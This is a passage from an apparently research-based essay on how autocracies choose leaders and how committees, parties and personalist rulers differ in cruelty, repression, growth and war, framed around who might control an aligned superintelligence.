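Discussion can make a group's views more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who already admired de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them. One explanation is that people mostly hear arguments for the view most of them already hold. Another is that they adjust what they say to look good to the others. In either case, discussion would probably push a politburo further in the direction its members already leaned, whether harsh or mild.

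The messages that teams exchanged in Luhan and colleagues' experiment show how people can talk one another into selfishness. Members of 22 of the 30 teams argued for keeping more for themselves. In 11 teams, someone used fairness as a reason to give less, for example by arguing that the recipients wouldn't have shared either.

### Cruelty under cover of a group

Groups may not affect cruelty in the same way as selfishness. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, gave 795 Slovak students the chance to pay a small amount to reduce a stranger's reward. The share who did so depended on how they decided:

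- 4% when each person decided alone
- 13% when three people chose secretly and one of their choices, picked at random, counted for the group
- 7% when the three could see one another's choices
- 2% when the three discussed it and had to agree

Bauer and colleagues think people felt less responsible when nobody could tell whose choice had counted. They also found the difference between secret group choices and individual ones beyond the student experiment, in a representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. It appeared again among another 3,349 adults who could choose to be kind as well as cruel, though fewer people were destructive overall. The 2% figure for joint decisions has less support because it comes only from the student experiment.

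Discussion made teams more selfish in the dictator game but less destructive in this experiment, where destroying the stranger's money meant losing some of their own. Both results would make sense if discussion mainly helps people notice what is good for themselves. A politburo would then tend to reject cruelty that hurts its members' interests and accept cruelty that benefits them. With a superintelligence, even pointless cruelty might have almost no downside for the members, so they would have much less reason to reject it.

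Being seen by colleagues may not restrain politburo members as it did the students, who probably wanted to appear kind. In a party that admires toughness, a member might vote for a cruel policy because the others are watching. Studies of ordinary adults, however large, can't show how people behave after decades in such a party.

### Committees make fewer mistakes

Groups seem to do better when a problem has a right answer. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2005), Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and John Morgan had students set interest rates for a simulated economy. Groups made better decisions than individuals on average and took no longer to make them, whether they used majority rule or needed unanimity. In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot had students at the London School of Economics play a similar game in committees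 of five, and the groups again did better.

This fits the earlier arithmetic on independent errors, in which a majority of seven makes fewer mistakes than one ruler. But the students shared a goal and had no reason to fear one another, so anyone who noticed a mistake could point it out. To do the same, a politburo member might have to contradict the person who appointed him. If the members keep quiet to protect their careers, the committee will make the same mistakes as its leader.

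## How autocracies choose their next leader

Autocrats, unlike students given power at random in experiments, get it by winning a war, staging a coup, inheriting it, pleasing the previous ruler or rising through a party. Each route favours different qualities. A country's usual route to power therefore affects what sort of person would control an aligned superintelligence there, and how easily anyone could replace that person.

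### What each route rewards

People who found a regime by war or revolution have usually spent years ordering others to kill and risking their own lives. Anyone who couldn't bear this would have given up early, so the survivors tend to be ruthless. They also tend to have conviction, because someone who mainly wanted luxury would be unlikely to endure a guerrilla war. Many of the rulers Ludwig called visionaries therefore probably came to power this way.

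Founders are also hard to remove. *The rise predicts the fall* (2018), a study of how non-democratic leaders gain and lose power, found that rivals were substantially less likely to oust leaders who had shown strength while taking power than those who took over through normal succession or a reshuffle of the elite. So the route to power that probably selects most strongly for ruthlessness also produces rulers whom colleagues struggle to check.

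A coup usually requires deceit, since the plotter needs troops and rulers give command of them to people they trust. Milton Obote promoted Idi Amin to command Uganda's army, and Amin overthrew him in January 1971. Ambition may not have been Amin's only motive, since he had reason to believe that Obote was about to arrest him. A more scrupulous general in that position might also have overthrown Obote.

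A ruler who designates his own successor wants someone who will wait patiently and protect his family afterwards. Candidates therefore gain by seeming loyal and harmless, whether or not they are. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev's choice of successor went wrong in Kazakhstan. He handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019, after 29 years, but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests over fuel prices spread in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful allies of his, including the intelligence chief.

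An eldest son who inherits under a fixed rule doesn't have to compete for the job, so his character has little to do with how he got it. A party official has to satisfy one superior after another for perhaps thirty years. That takes patience and self-control, which both kind and cruel people can have.

### The crown-prince problem

If a ruler names no heir, his officials can't count on anyone to reward their loyalty after he dies. As he ages, they have less reason to stay loyal and more reason to prepare for a fight over the succession. Naming an heir reassures them, but the heir attracts supporters who could help him take over early. The political scientist John Herz described this crown-prince problem in 1952.

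The economist Gordon Tullock's solution, in *Autocracy* (1987), was to let the eldest son inherit. Officials then know whom to rally around, and the heir is young enough to wait. Suppose a ruler is 60, everyone lives to 75, and a plotter who fails is killed. If the heir is the ruler's 57-year-old brother, he can wait and rule for three years, or seize power now and rule for 18. He gains by plotting if his chance of success is above one in six. A 30-year-old son would rule for 30 years if he waited or 45 if he seized power now, so he gains by plotting only if his chance is above two in three.

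In the game-theory paper *The Prince—or Better No Prince?* (2017), Konrad and Mui find that appointing a successor makes him more dangerous to the ruler. But he can also protect the ruler from other challengers, because he expects to get the throne and doesn't want anyone else to take it first.

Even a harmless heir can cause trouble if the elite rejects the choice. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz mention that many observers trace the elite unrest before Egypt's 2011 revolution to Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son Gamal. In Zimbabwe, the military removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife, Grace, to succeed him. Most authoritarian rulers avoid the problem by not naming a successor, which leaves their colleagues to choose one later.

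### How much fixed rules help

Medieval Europe provides the best data on succession rules, because its monarchies had different rules and wrote them down. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) covers 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. It counts a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects | Brother inherits |
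|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

A monarch's yearly risk of being deposed, calculated by dividing the share deposed by the average reign, was about 0.7% where the eldest son inherited, 4% where the elite elected the monarch, and 6% where a brother inherited. Brothers were clear successors but close in age to the king, whereas elective monarchies often had no clear successor. The figures suggest that an impatient heir was a greater danger than having no clear heir.

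Kings may have been able to impose inheritance by the eldest son only where they were already strong. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared periods within the same state, and the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under eldest-son inheritance than under election. This comparison rules out fixed differences between states as the explanation, but not the possibility that a state changed its succession rule just as its kings were becoming stronger.

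They also found that monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by a son. This is weaker evidence for Tullock's argument that the expected successor affects the risk of a coup. A usurper seldom leaves the throne to his victim's son, so the coup itself could explain why a brother succeeded.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, studied successions that followed a monarch's natural death, since a fatal illness is unlikely to depend on whether the country is close to civil war. Across 28 states over 800 years, these successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, and the risk was lower where the eldest son inherited.

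Letting the eldest son inherit made succession safer, but he might be incompetent or a young child. Kokkonen and Sundell's earlier study found that this rule at first made foreign enemies more likely to depose the king, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult rulers who were readier for battle.

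Most modern dictators aren't kings, but some still pass power to their sons. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, studied 258 non-monarchic rulers since the Second World War. Where no party had chosen a ruler before, the elite tended to accept the ruler's son. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from the party too. Officials seem to settle for a son when they have no other way to avoid a fight among themselves.

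A written succession rule can have some of the same effect. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts. They argue that this is because some ambitious insiders have more to gain from waiting than from plotting. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, considers constitutional rules more important for modern dictatorships than either heredity or parties. In her account, a good rule must lower the risk of a coup enough for the ruler to leave peacefully and give the successor enough power to take over peacefully.

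It is hard to tell whether succession rules prevent coups, because a dictator who fears a coup may refuse to name a successor until the danger has passed. Countries with succession rules would then have fewer coups even if the rules did nothing. Officials can also ignore a rule. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over under the constitution, but power passed smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, because the most powerful people agreed on him.

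### When a dictator dies in office

A dictator's death looks like a natural opportunity for change, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that it seldom is. They studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office from 1946 to 2012, and gave the main figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*:

| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
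|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup that year | 6% | 32% |

The comparison exaggerates the calming effect of a leader's death, because the other ways of leaving office include coups and revolts, which often aim to end the regime. Leaders who died in office had also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others, so most of their potential enemies had already decided to put up with them. The surviving officials usually want to keep their positions and therefore agree on a replacement quickly.

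According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. But only about ten of the 79 regimes whose leader died had fallen a year later, and about three of those became democracies.

But data on whether regimes survive miss much of what matters about a leader's character, because a new ruler can treat people very differently within the same regime. Uzbekistan counts as a regime that survived, yet Mirziyoyev closed the notorious Jaslyk prison and largely ended forced labour in the cotton harvest. He remained an autocrat, and many of the same officials stayed in office.

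Rulers who have become too strong to remove often die in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that this happened to half of the personalist leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years and were 65 or older. Coups removed only 10% of all leaders who had lasted 20 years.

A new leader usually starts with less power than the old one had. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that the arrangements ageing leaders make for their succession constrain the next leader, but only for a time. They tested this with a measure of leaders' power based on Google's collection of digitised books. If this is right, a leader who gained control of a superintelligence in his second year in power would face more resistance from colleagues than if he gained it in his fifteenth.

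### Performance and connections in the Chinese Communist Party

Promotion through a party is the route that matters most for collective party rule, and researchers have studied it most closely in China. The country's top decision-making body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which has had seven members in recent decades, except from 2002 to 2012, when it had nine. The committee decides which provincial leaders to promote. Many economists have thought that it favors those whose provinces grow fastest, which would give officials a strong reason to pursue growth and help explain China's boom.

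Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, tested whether China's Communist Party promotes officials for economic growth, using a database of members of the Central Committee, the larger body from which the top leaders come. They found no evidence that strong growth earned anyone a higher rank at any party congress since the economic reforms began. Education, ties to top leaders and success in collecting revenue all helped.

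Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014), in *Political Selection in China*, suggested that both sides were partly right. They studied provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009, and counted a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a member of the Standing Committee. An increase in economic growth of one standard deviation raised a connected leader's chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more than an unconnected leader's, a large difference given that the average chance was 7%. Connected leaders whose provinces grew slowly were unlikely to be promoted.

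Ties to senior politicians who didn't decide on promotions had no similar effect, and Jia and colleagues found no sign that connected leaders got extra money from Beijing to boost their growth figures. These findings make it less likely that connected leaders were promoted because of other advantages.

They think connections matter because they make officials loyal. Growth and connections together helped most when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, as Tullock's argument about heirs would predict, since a younger man can wait. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a patron who trusts an official can also promote him for competence without fearing betrayal.

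Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, studied Chinese party secretaries and government heads appointed between 1999 and 2007 in provinces, prefectures and counties. Economic performance counted for more in promotion at lower levels, even after they accounted for connections. They argue that this lets the leadership get growth from officials too junior to threaten it while choosing people near the top for loyalty.

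This explanation would reconcile the studies, but part of the evidence for it is shaky. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, found no correlation between growth and promotion among prefecture leaders, who rank between province and county. He repeated the main studies that had reported one and found that their results came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the statistical model. He thinks growth may still matter for county leaders, but concedes that the evidence is only correlational.

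The most recent of these studies also covers the longest period, 1978 to 2020. In *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, Su and Tao (2024) found that growth did not improve provincial officials' chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did. This counts against Jia and colleagues' result on growth, though an average across all officials could hide an effect that exists only for connected ones. The studies largely agree that connections help, at least near the top. Francois, Trebbi and Xiao, in *Factions in Nondemocracies*, also found that belonging to a faction gave officials a substantial advantage.

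Patronage matters for a committee that might control a superintelligence mainly because a committee gives much less protection against bad values when one person appoints all its members, as the earlier calculation showed. But Francois and colleagues also found that the party systematically balances factions against each other at different levels. As long as that continues, the members have different patrons, and the committee should be more varied than a group of one leader's protégés.

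### Whether a party filters out dangerous people

These studies measured growth, revenue, education and connections, but not whether the officials who rose were cruel or kind. Similarly, the research on succession rules measured coups and civil wars, not leaders' character. A party could do well on all of these measures and still promote people who would do terrible things with a superintelligence.

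A small bias in promotion can grow into a large one over a long career. Suppose 5% of a party's recruits are highly manipulative, reaching the top takes eight promotions, and a manipulator is 1.3 times as likely as anyone else to get each one. Manipulators will make up 30% of the people at the top. If everyone else is instead 1.3 times as likely as a manipulator to get each promotion, manipulators will make up only 0.6%. A coup leader may have gone through only one or two contests of this kind. A party could therefore be much better or much worse than a coup at screening out manipulators, depending on which group the bias favors, even if the bias is too small for anyone to notice in a single promotion.

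The best reason to expect a party to filter candidates well is that hundreds of colleagues watch each one over decades. Those colleagues have good reason to keep out anyone who might one day imprison them. Rival factions have a motive to expose anything damaging in a candidate's past, though his patron has a motive to hide it.

However, colleagues mostly have reason to block people who are dangerous to colleagues. An official who was brutal to prisoners but loyal and considerate to his peers might look to them like an excellent choice. They would also detect some dangerous people much more easily than others. Suppose a party recruits equal numbers of impulsive sadists and self-controlled ones who are very good at hiding their sadism, and at each of eight postings it exposes and removes 30% of the impulsive ones and 3% of the self-controlled ones. By the end, the party has removed about 58%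 of its sadists, but among those left, the self-controlled outnumber the impulsive by almost 14 to 1.

*The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of how well Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy, provides some evidence that promotion can reward deception. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not predict promotion. The study's explanation is that the government wanted to reward good performance and underestimated how much officials misreported it. If so, even a party that sincerely tries to promote on merit can end up favouring people who are willing to lie.

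Good performance may not be reassuring either. Officials enforced the One Child Policy partly through forced abortions and sterilisations, and a mayor who refused to use them might well have reported worse results. Economic growth is a less troubling target, but a mayor can raise it by evicting farmers from land that a developer wants.

### Ordinary heirs

If competition favours ruthless people, a ruler chosen without one might be less dangerous. *Are autocratic successors less fierce?* (2005) lists two reasons why successors might be milder than the tyrants they follow. Tyrants fear fierce subordinates and may keep them away from power. And hereditary monarchy doesn't select for love of power, an idea Caplan attributes to Tullock.

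A simple genetic calculation shows how quickly a dynasty's heirs could lose its founder's unusual ruthlessness. Suppose the founder is two standard deviations more ruthless than average, everyone in the family marries an average person, and half of the variation in ruthlessness comes from genes whose effects add up. The founder's son would then be half a standard deviation above average, and his grandson a quarter of one.

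Upbringing could easily outweigh this. Saddam Hussein's elder son, Uday, grew up in a palace where hardly anyone could refuse him, and killed one of his father's attendants at a party in 1988. Dictators may also choose among their sons, as Kim Jong-il did when he passed over two older sons for Kim Jong-un. A father who wants his regime to survive may prefer the toughest son.

Bashar al-Assad is a harder case for the argument. He was training as an eye doctor in London and became heir to the Syrian presidency only because his elder brother died in a car crash in 1994. After protests began in 2011, his forces bombed Syrian cities and tortured prisoners on a huge scale. Perhaps he was always more ruthless than he seemed, or perhaps he was a fairly ordinary man who was prepared to do this to stay in power. If he was fairly ordinary, choosing a leader without competition helps less than Tullock's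 argument suggests, although a ruler with a superintelligence might never face such a threat to his power.

A lottery would remove the advantage of ruthlessness. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot but elected its generals, presumably because an incompetent general could lose a war. In the example of the party with eight promotions, a ruler chosen by lot would have a 5% chance of being a manipulator, compared with 30% if the party slightly favours manipulators and 0.6% if it slightly favours everyone else. No study of party promotion shows which of these groups parties favour.

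Heredity and lotteries tend to produce less capable rulers, which is one reason elites have often preferred other methods. An aligned superintelligence would make a ruler's ability matter less, because it could plan a war or run a ministry for a ruler who had no talent for either. Choosing rulers for decency, or at least no longer choosing them for toughness, would then be more practical. But someone would have to introduce the new method, and an autocrat who already controlled the AI would have little reason to submit to a new way of choosing rulers.

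## Comparisons of leaders and regimes

How an autocracy chooses its leader matters only if different leaders would rule differently. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing countries before and after a change of leader, and by comparing dictatorships that one person dominates with ones where colleagues can restrain the leader. The outcomes they can measure across many countries are mainly economic growth, repression and war.

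### What happens to growth when a leader dies

Growth under two successive leaders is hard to compare because the economy affects when leaders change. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and officers are less likely to stage a coup when growth is high. A recession might therefore bring a new leader to power just before a recovery that would have come anyway.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. A heart attack or plane crash can happen at any point in the business cycle, so the timing of the change of leader is effectively random. They left out assassinations because a crisis might provoke them. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and 57 of those deaths were usable.

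For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Some countries did better under the new leader and others did worse, so the average change was almost zero. But the changes were unusually large in both directions. Their variance was 31% higher than it would have been if leaders made no difference. The effect on growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average is then

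*√[(J − 1) × v / (T × (1 − r))]*

Here J is the ratio of the actual variance to the expected variance (1.31), v is the variance of annual growth (0.06²), T is the number of years on each side of the death (5), and r is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If r is 0, the effect is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. If successors resemble their predecessors, each death changes leader quality less, so the same data imply a larger effect, about 2.1 points at r = 0.5.

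The next step was to see where leaders mattered most. The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least this unusual if leaders made no difference:

| | Deaths | Probability if leaders made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 22 | 11% |
| Autocracies | 29 | 4% |
| Autocracies with parties | 15 | 60% |
| Autocracies without parties | 9 | 0.1% |

The first two figures are close, but the contrast between democracies and autocracies is clearer in other versions of the test. When Jones and Olken also skipped the first year after the death, for example, the probabilities were 71% for democracies and 2% for autocracies. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation difference between autocrats changes growth by 2.1 percentage points a year.

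The comparison between autocracies with and without parties is the closest the study comes to comparing a dictator with a ruling party, and it favours the institutional view. However, it is based on 24 deaths, and a country can have a party that does nothing to restrain its leader. Two of the study's most dramatic changes in growth after a leader's death occurred in one-party states. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel and 2.4% after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

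Jones and Olken found no detectable effect of leaders in the poorest countries. They speculate that a weak state may limit what even an autocrat can do. If so, leaders should matter more as the state gets better at carrying out their orders, and an obedient superintelligence would carry them out far better than any civil service.

They also found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed after his death. If power steadily corrupted rulers, we might expect growth to improve more after the death of someone who had ruled for thirty years. But growth is a poor measure of corruption, because a ruler can become crueller while the economy does well.

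A later study by the same two economists, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since luck often decides which ones succeed. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one. This suggests that one person can sometimes keep an autocracy in place, so a country's form of rule may depend partly on who the ruler is.

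### Which leaders deserve the credit

Identifying good and bad leaders is much harder than showing that leaders differ. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect.

A rough calculation with Jones and Olken's numbers shows that this is compatible with their result. Suppose leaders' true effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, random variation in annual growth has a standard deviation of 6 points, and a leader rules for ten years. Chance alone would then give his average growth rate a standard deviation of 1.9 points (6/√10). If the country grew 3 points faster than normal under him, our best estimate is that he contributed 1.2 points and the rest was luck. The 95% range for his contribution runs from about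 −1.2 to 3.5 points, so he may have reduced growth.

Famous success stories such as Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore are therefore weak evidence that a particular autocrat governed well. A party that promotes officials for economic growth has the same problem, because a provincial leader usually has less than ten years to prove himself and much of the growth the party rewards will be due to luck.

### Personalism and repression

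Studies of growth after a leader's death treat each regime as a fixed type, but a regime's score on the personalism index in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) can change every year. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz recorded whether each of the eight facts described earlier, such as personal control of the security apparatus, was true of each dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010. They then combined the answers into a score in much the same way as examiners estimate a student's ability from a test with easy and hard questions.

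In the standard model of this kind, the probability that a fact is true of a leader with personalism p is

*1 / (1 + e^(−a(p − b)))*

Each fact has its own a and b. The value of b is the level of personalism at which the fact is true half the time, so it is high for things that only the most dominant leaders do. The value of a measures how well the fact separates leaders just below that level from those just above it. If a is 2, the probability that the fact is true rises from 12% to 88% as personalism goes from one unit below b to one unit above it.

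Wright found that personalism, party dominance and military rule are all unrelated to the usual measures of how democratic a country is. A high score on the index therefore doesn't simply mean that a country is very undemocratic, which makes the index useful for comparing dictatorships.

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of data and found that repression increases as a leader concentrates power, which the institutional view predicts. But part of the relationship may be built into the measure, because one of the eight facts is whether the leader imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial, which is itself repression. Repeating the analysis without that item would show how much of the relationship remains.

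In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), however, James Vreeland found that dictatorships with several political parties tend to practise more torture than those with one party or none. He argues that a multi-party system gives people room to oppose the government, and that some go further than the regime will tolerate and are tortured. Where the ruler allows no opposition, fewer people resist because they know what would happen if they did.

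Vreeland's result doesn't directly contradict the link between personalism and repression, because a dictatorship can have several parties and still be highly personalist, as Egypt was under Hosni Mubarak. Collective party rule also usually means rule by one party, so his multi-party category is a poor match for it. The result is more useful as a warning about measuring repression by counting victims. A government whose surveillance deterred all resistance might torture very few people, yet its subjects would be less free than Egyptians were under Mubarak.

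### Starting wars

Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) divides dictatorships according to whether civilians or officers run them and whether regime insiders can hold the leader to account:

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Insiders can't |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | Boss, such as Stalin |
| Military | Junta, such as Argentina from 1976 to 1983 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin |

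Weeks found that machines were no more likely overall to start international conflicts than democracies were, while the other three types were more belligerent. This is encouraging for collective party rule, and it is evidence against applying to governments the laboratory finding that groups compete more fiercely than individuals. Still, democracies start plenty of wars, and machines can too, as when a handful of Politburo members decided to invade Afghanistan in 1979.

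A committee restrains its leader only from doing what the other members dislike, so joint control isn't enough to prevent foolish wars. In a junta, officers can remove a leader who starts one, but Weeks argues that they are also more inclined than civilians to think force will work. The Argentine junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although no single officer could ignore the others.

Weeks argues that personalist leaders are more warlike because nobody can reliably restrain or remove them, and because the way they come to power favours people who are willing to use force. A party leader who gained sole control of an AI would no longer be restrained, but he might lack the temperament of someone who had fought his way to power. We can't tell from comparing regime types how much each reason contributes.

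Hostile neighbours could also explain some of the pattern, because they make a country more likely both to end up with a military ruler and to go to war, whoever is in charge. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after leaders died, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths are probably too few to reveal an effect.

### How personalist regimes end

Popular uprisings are a minor danger for most dictators. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, uprisings occur in fewer than 4% of years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign.

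Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that personalist regimes are more likely than party regimes to end violently and less likely to give way to democracy. Personalist rulers often end up dead, in prison or in exile. A party leader who loses power has a better chance of a quiet retirement, because his colleagues stay in office and have reason to treat him as they would want to be treated.

A personalist dictator has more to fear from losing power than the leaders of a ruling party do, which may help explain why personalist regimes are more repressive. If fear is the main cause, a dictator made secure by a superintelligence would behave better than historical data suggest, but he would behave worse if the main cause is that nobody can refuse his orders.

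### Miracles and disasters

If leaders matter more in autocracies, autocracies should have more economic miracles and more disasters. The argument about putting all of a country's wealth under one manager leads to the same prediction. Almeida and Ferreira found that growth varies more among less democratic countries, which fits this prediction. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen also found in a 2018 study that economic outcomes vary more under autocracy.

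Jones and Olken's estimate suggests how large the differences could be. Suppose two autocracies would both grow at 2% a year under an average leader, but one gets a leader a standard deviation better than average and the other gets one a standard deviation worse. After twenty years, income would have more than doubled in the first country and fallen slightly in the second.

Some of the extra variation has causes other than leaders. Many autocracies depend on oil or another commodity, so their economies rise and fall with its price. Autocracies' statistics are also less reliable. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. Multiplying every growth rate by 1.35 would also make the gaps between countries 35% wider.

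Studies of how much outcomes vary usually compare autocracies with democracies. To show that a committee is safer than a dictator, we would need to find that outcomes vary less under collective party rule than under personalist rule. Jones and Olken's split by party comes closer to that comparison, but it covers only economic growth and includes very few leaders' deaths.

### Mass violence since 1800

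*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* looks at the worst outcomes directly. It counts 116 episodes of intentional mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in all. It then classifies deaths from mass violence by the type of regime responsible and by whether the killers were ideological fanatics:

| | Deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
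| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | – | under 3% |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

A fanatic here is someone who is absolutely certain of a doctrine, divides humanity into the righteous and the evil, and will use any means against the evil. The authors say that they aren't historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. It is hard to decide when to treat a famine as intentional. The famine after Mao's Great Leap Forward killed between 15 and 45 million people, enough to change these percentages considerably.

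The paper argues that ideology deserves more attention than the political system because fanatics more often create totalitarian systems than emerge from them. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin and Mao embraced revolutionary violence long before they ruled.

But totalitarian and fanatical regimes overlap partly by definition. The essay defines totalitarianism as authoritarian rule with complete ideological control and mass mobilisation, so most totalitarian regimes are bound to look fanatical. Fanatics were responsible for 138 million of the 153 million deaths under totalitarian regimes (90%), and for about 36 million of the roughly 100 million other deaths. Ideology therefore looks important outside totalitarian regimes too, but much less dominant than the overall figure of 69% suggests.

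The essay also distinguishes ideology from personality. People with strong dark traits are usually self-interested, whereas many fanatics will die for their cause. Some fanatics commit atrocities out of sincere conviction, without being unusually callous or sadistic. A dictator also needs huge numbers of people to carry out a genocide, and he can recruit them through a shared doctrine but not through his own cruelty.

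The last of these arguments is strong for past regimes but would be much weaker if an AI could do the killing, because a ruler who enjoyed cruelty would no longer need a doctrine to recruit people. Ideology could still determine what he wanted, though.

The history of communism supports both sides. Regimes with similar doctrines killed on a huge scale under Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, in countries with very different cultures, which suggests that the doctrine mattered. Yet mass killing largely stopped in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died, although both countries remained officially Marxist-Leninist. Either the ruler mattered a great deal, or his successors no longer believed the doctrine in the same way. The essay guesses that only 5–25% of today's Chinese Communist Party members are true believers and that most are careerists.

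It is hard to separate the effects of ideology and personality in the worst cases because, according to the essay, leaders of fanatical movements almost always had highly elevated dark traits. The essay's classification also doesn't separate one-man rule from collective rule. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all fanatical, probably high in dark traits, and largely unchecked by colleagues, so ideology, personality or one-man rule could each explain what they did.

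Leopold II of Belgium is a rare case of one person ruling under two systems at once. At home he was a constitutional king who had to work with a parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, and millions of people died there while his agents used murder and mutilation to extract rubber. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the originators of selectorate theory, has used Leopold to argue that institutions matter more than character. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Leopold might have treated Belgians better than Africans even with absolute power over both. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* classes the Congo as mainly a case of greed, though colonial racism contributed.

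### Cause and effect when disasters are rare

One crisis can produce both a dominant leader and a violent government. After part of the Turkish army attempted a coup in July 2016, the government arrested tens of thousands of people. The following year, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum that greatly expanded his powers. The coup attempt helped cause the rise in both repression and personalism.

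A leader's character can also lead to personalism. A ruthless general secretary is more likely than a mild one to purge his colleagues and take over the police. If he then treats the public brutally, researchers may attribute this to the loss of collective rule, when his ruthlessness would explain both. Comparing the same leader at different times helps, because his personality probably changes less than his power does. But this comparison can still mislead, because a leader might seize control of the security forces when he already plans a crackdown.

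The most important outcomes are rare. In the mass-violence data, the ten worst episodes account for 68% of all deaths. If one autocrat in fifty would cause a catastrophe on that scale, a random sample of 29 autocrats, the number in Jones and Olken's study, would have a 56% chance of including no such autocrat, and a sample of nine would have an 83% chance. The average for such a sample could therefore look reassuring even if the worst dictators caused nearly all the harm.

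The ten worst cases are too few for us to separate the possible causes, and several are closely connected, so they aren't ten independent tests of what unchecked rulers do. Hitler's rise owed much to the First World War, and Mao's revolution drew on Soviet support and the chaos of the Japanese invasion.

### Whether autocracies are becoming more personalist

CNAS reports that personalist dictatorships made up 23% of autocracies in 1988 and 40% in 2010, the last year in that data series. Most newer figures don't measure personalism. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* estimates that 41% of the world's population lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9% in 2005. A country can become more autocratic under a party or a single leader, so this increase doesn't show that personalism has kept rising.

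*The Return of Dictatorship* (Ekiert and Dasanaike 2024) uses expert ratings of whether a regime presents its ruler as having extraordinary personal qualities and whether the legislature can restrain the executive. In countries such as Russia, Turkey and Nicaragua, the ratings have moved toward one-man rule. But Ekiert and Dasanaike chose their cases from the countries where democracy had declined most over the past two decades, so the ratings can't show what is happening in a typical autocracy.

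They also regard strongmen as symptoms of deeper changes, including the 2008 financial crisis, rising inequality and the growing economic weight of authoritarian states. If they are right, a strongman who was removed would often be replaced by another. They note that some of the most dramatic shifts occurred in states with strong institutions, so a capable bureaucracy may help a leader take control instead of stopping him.

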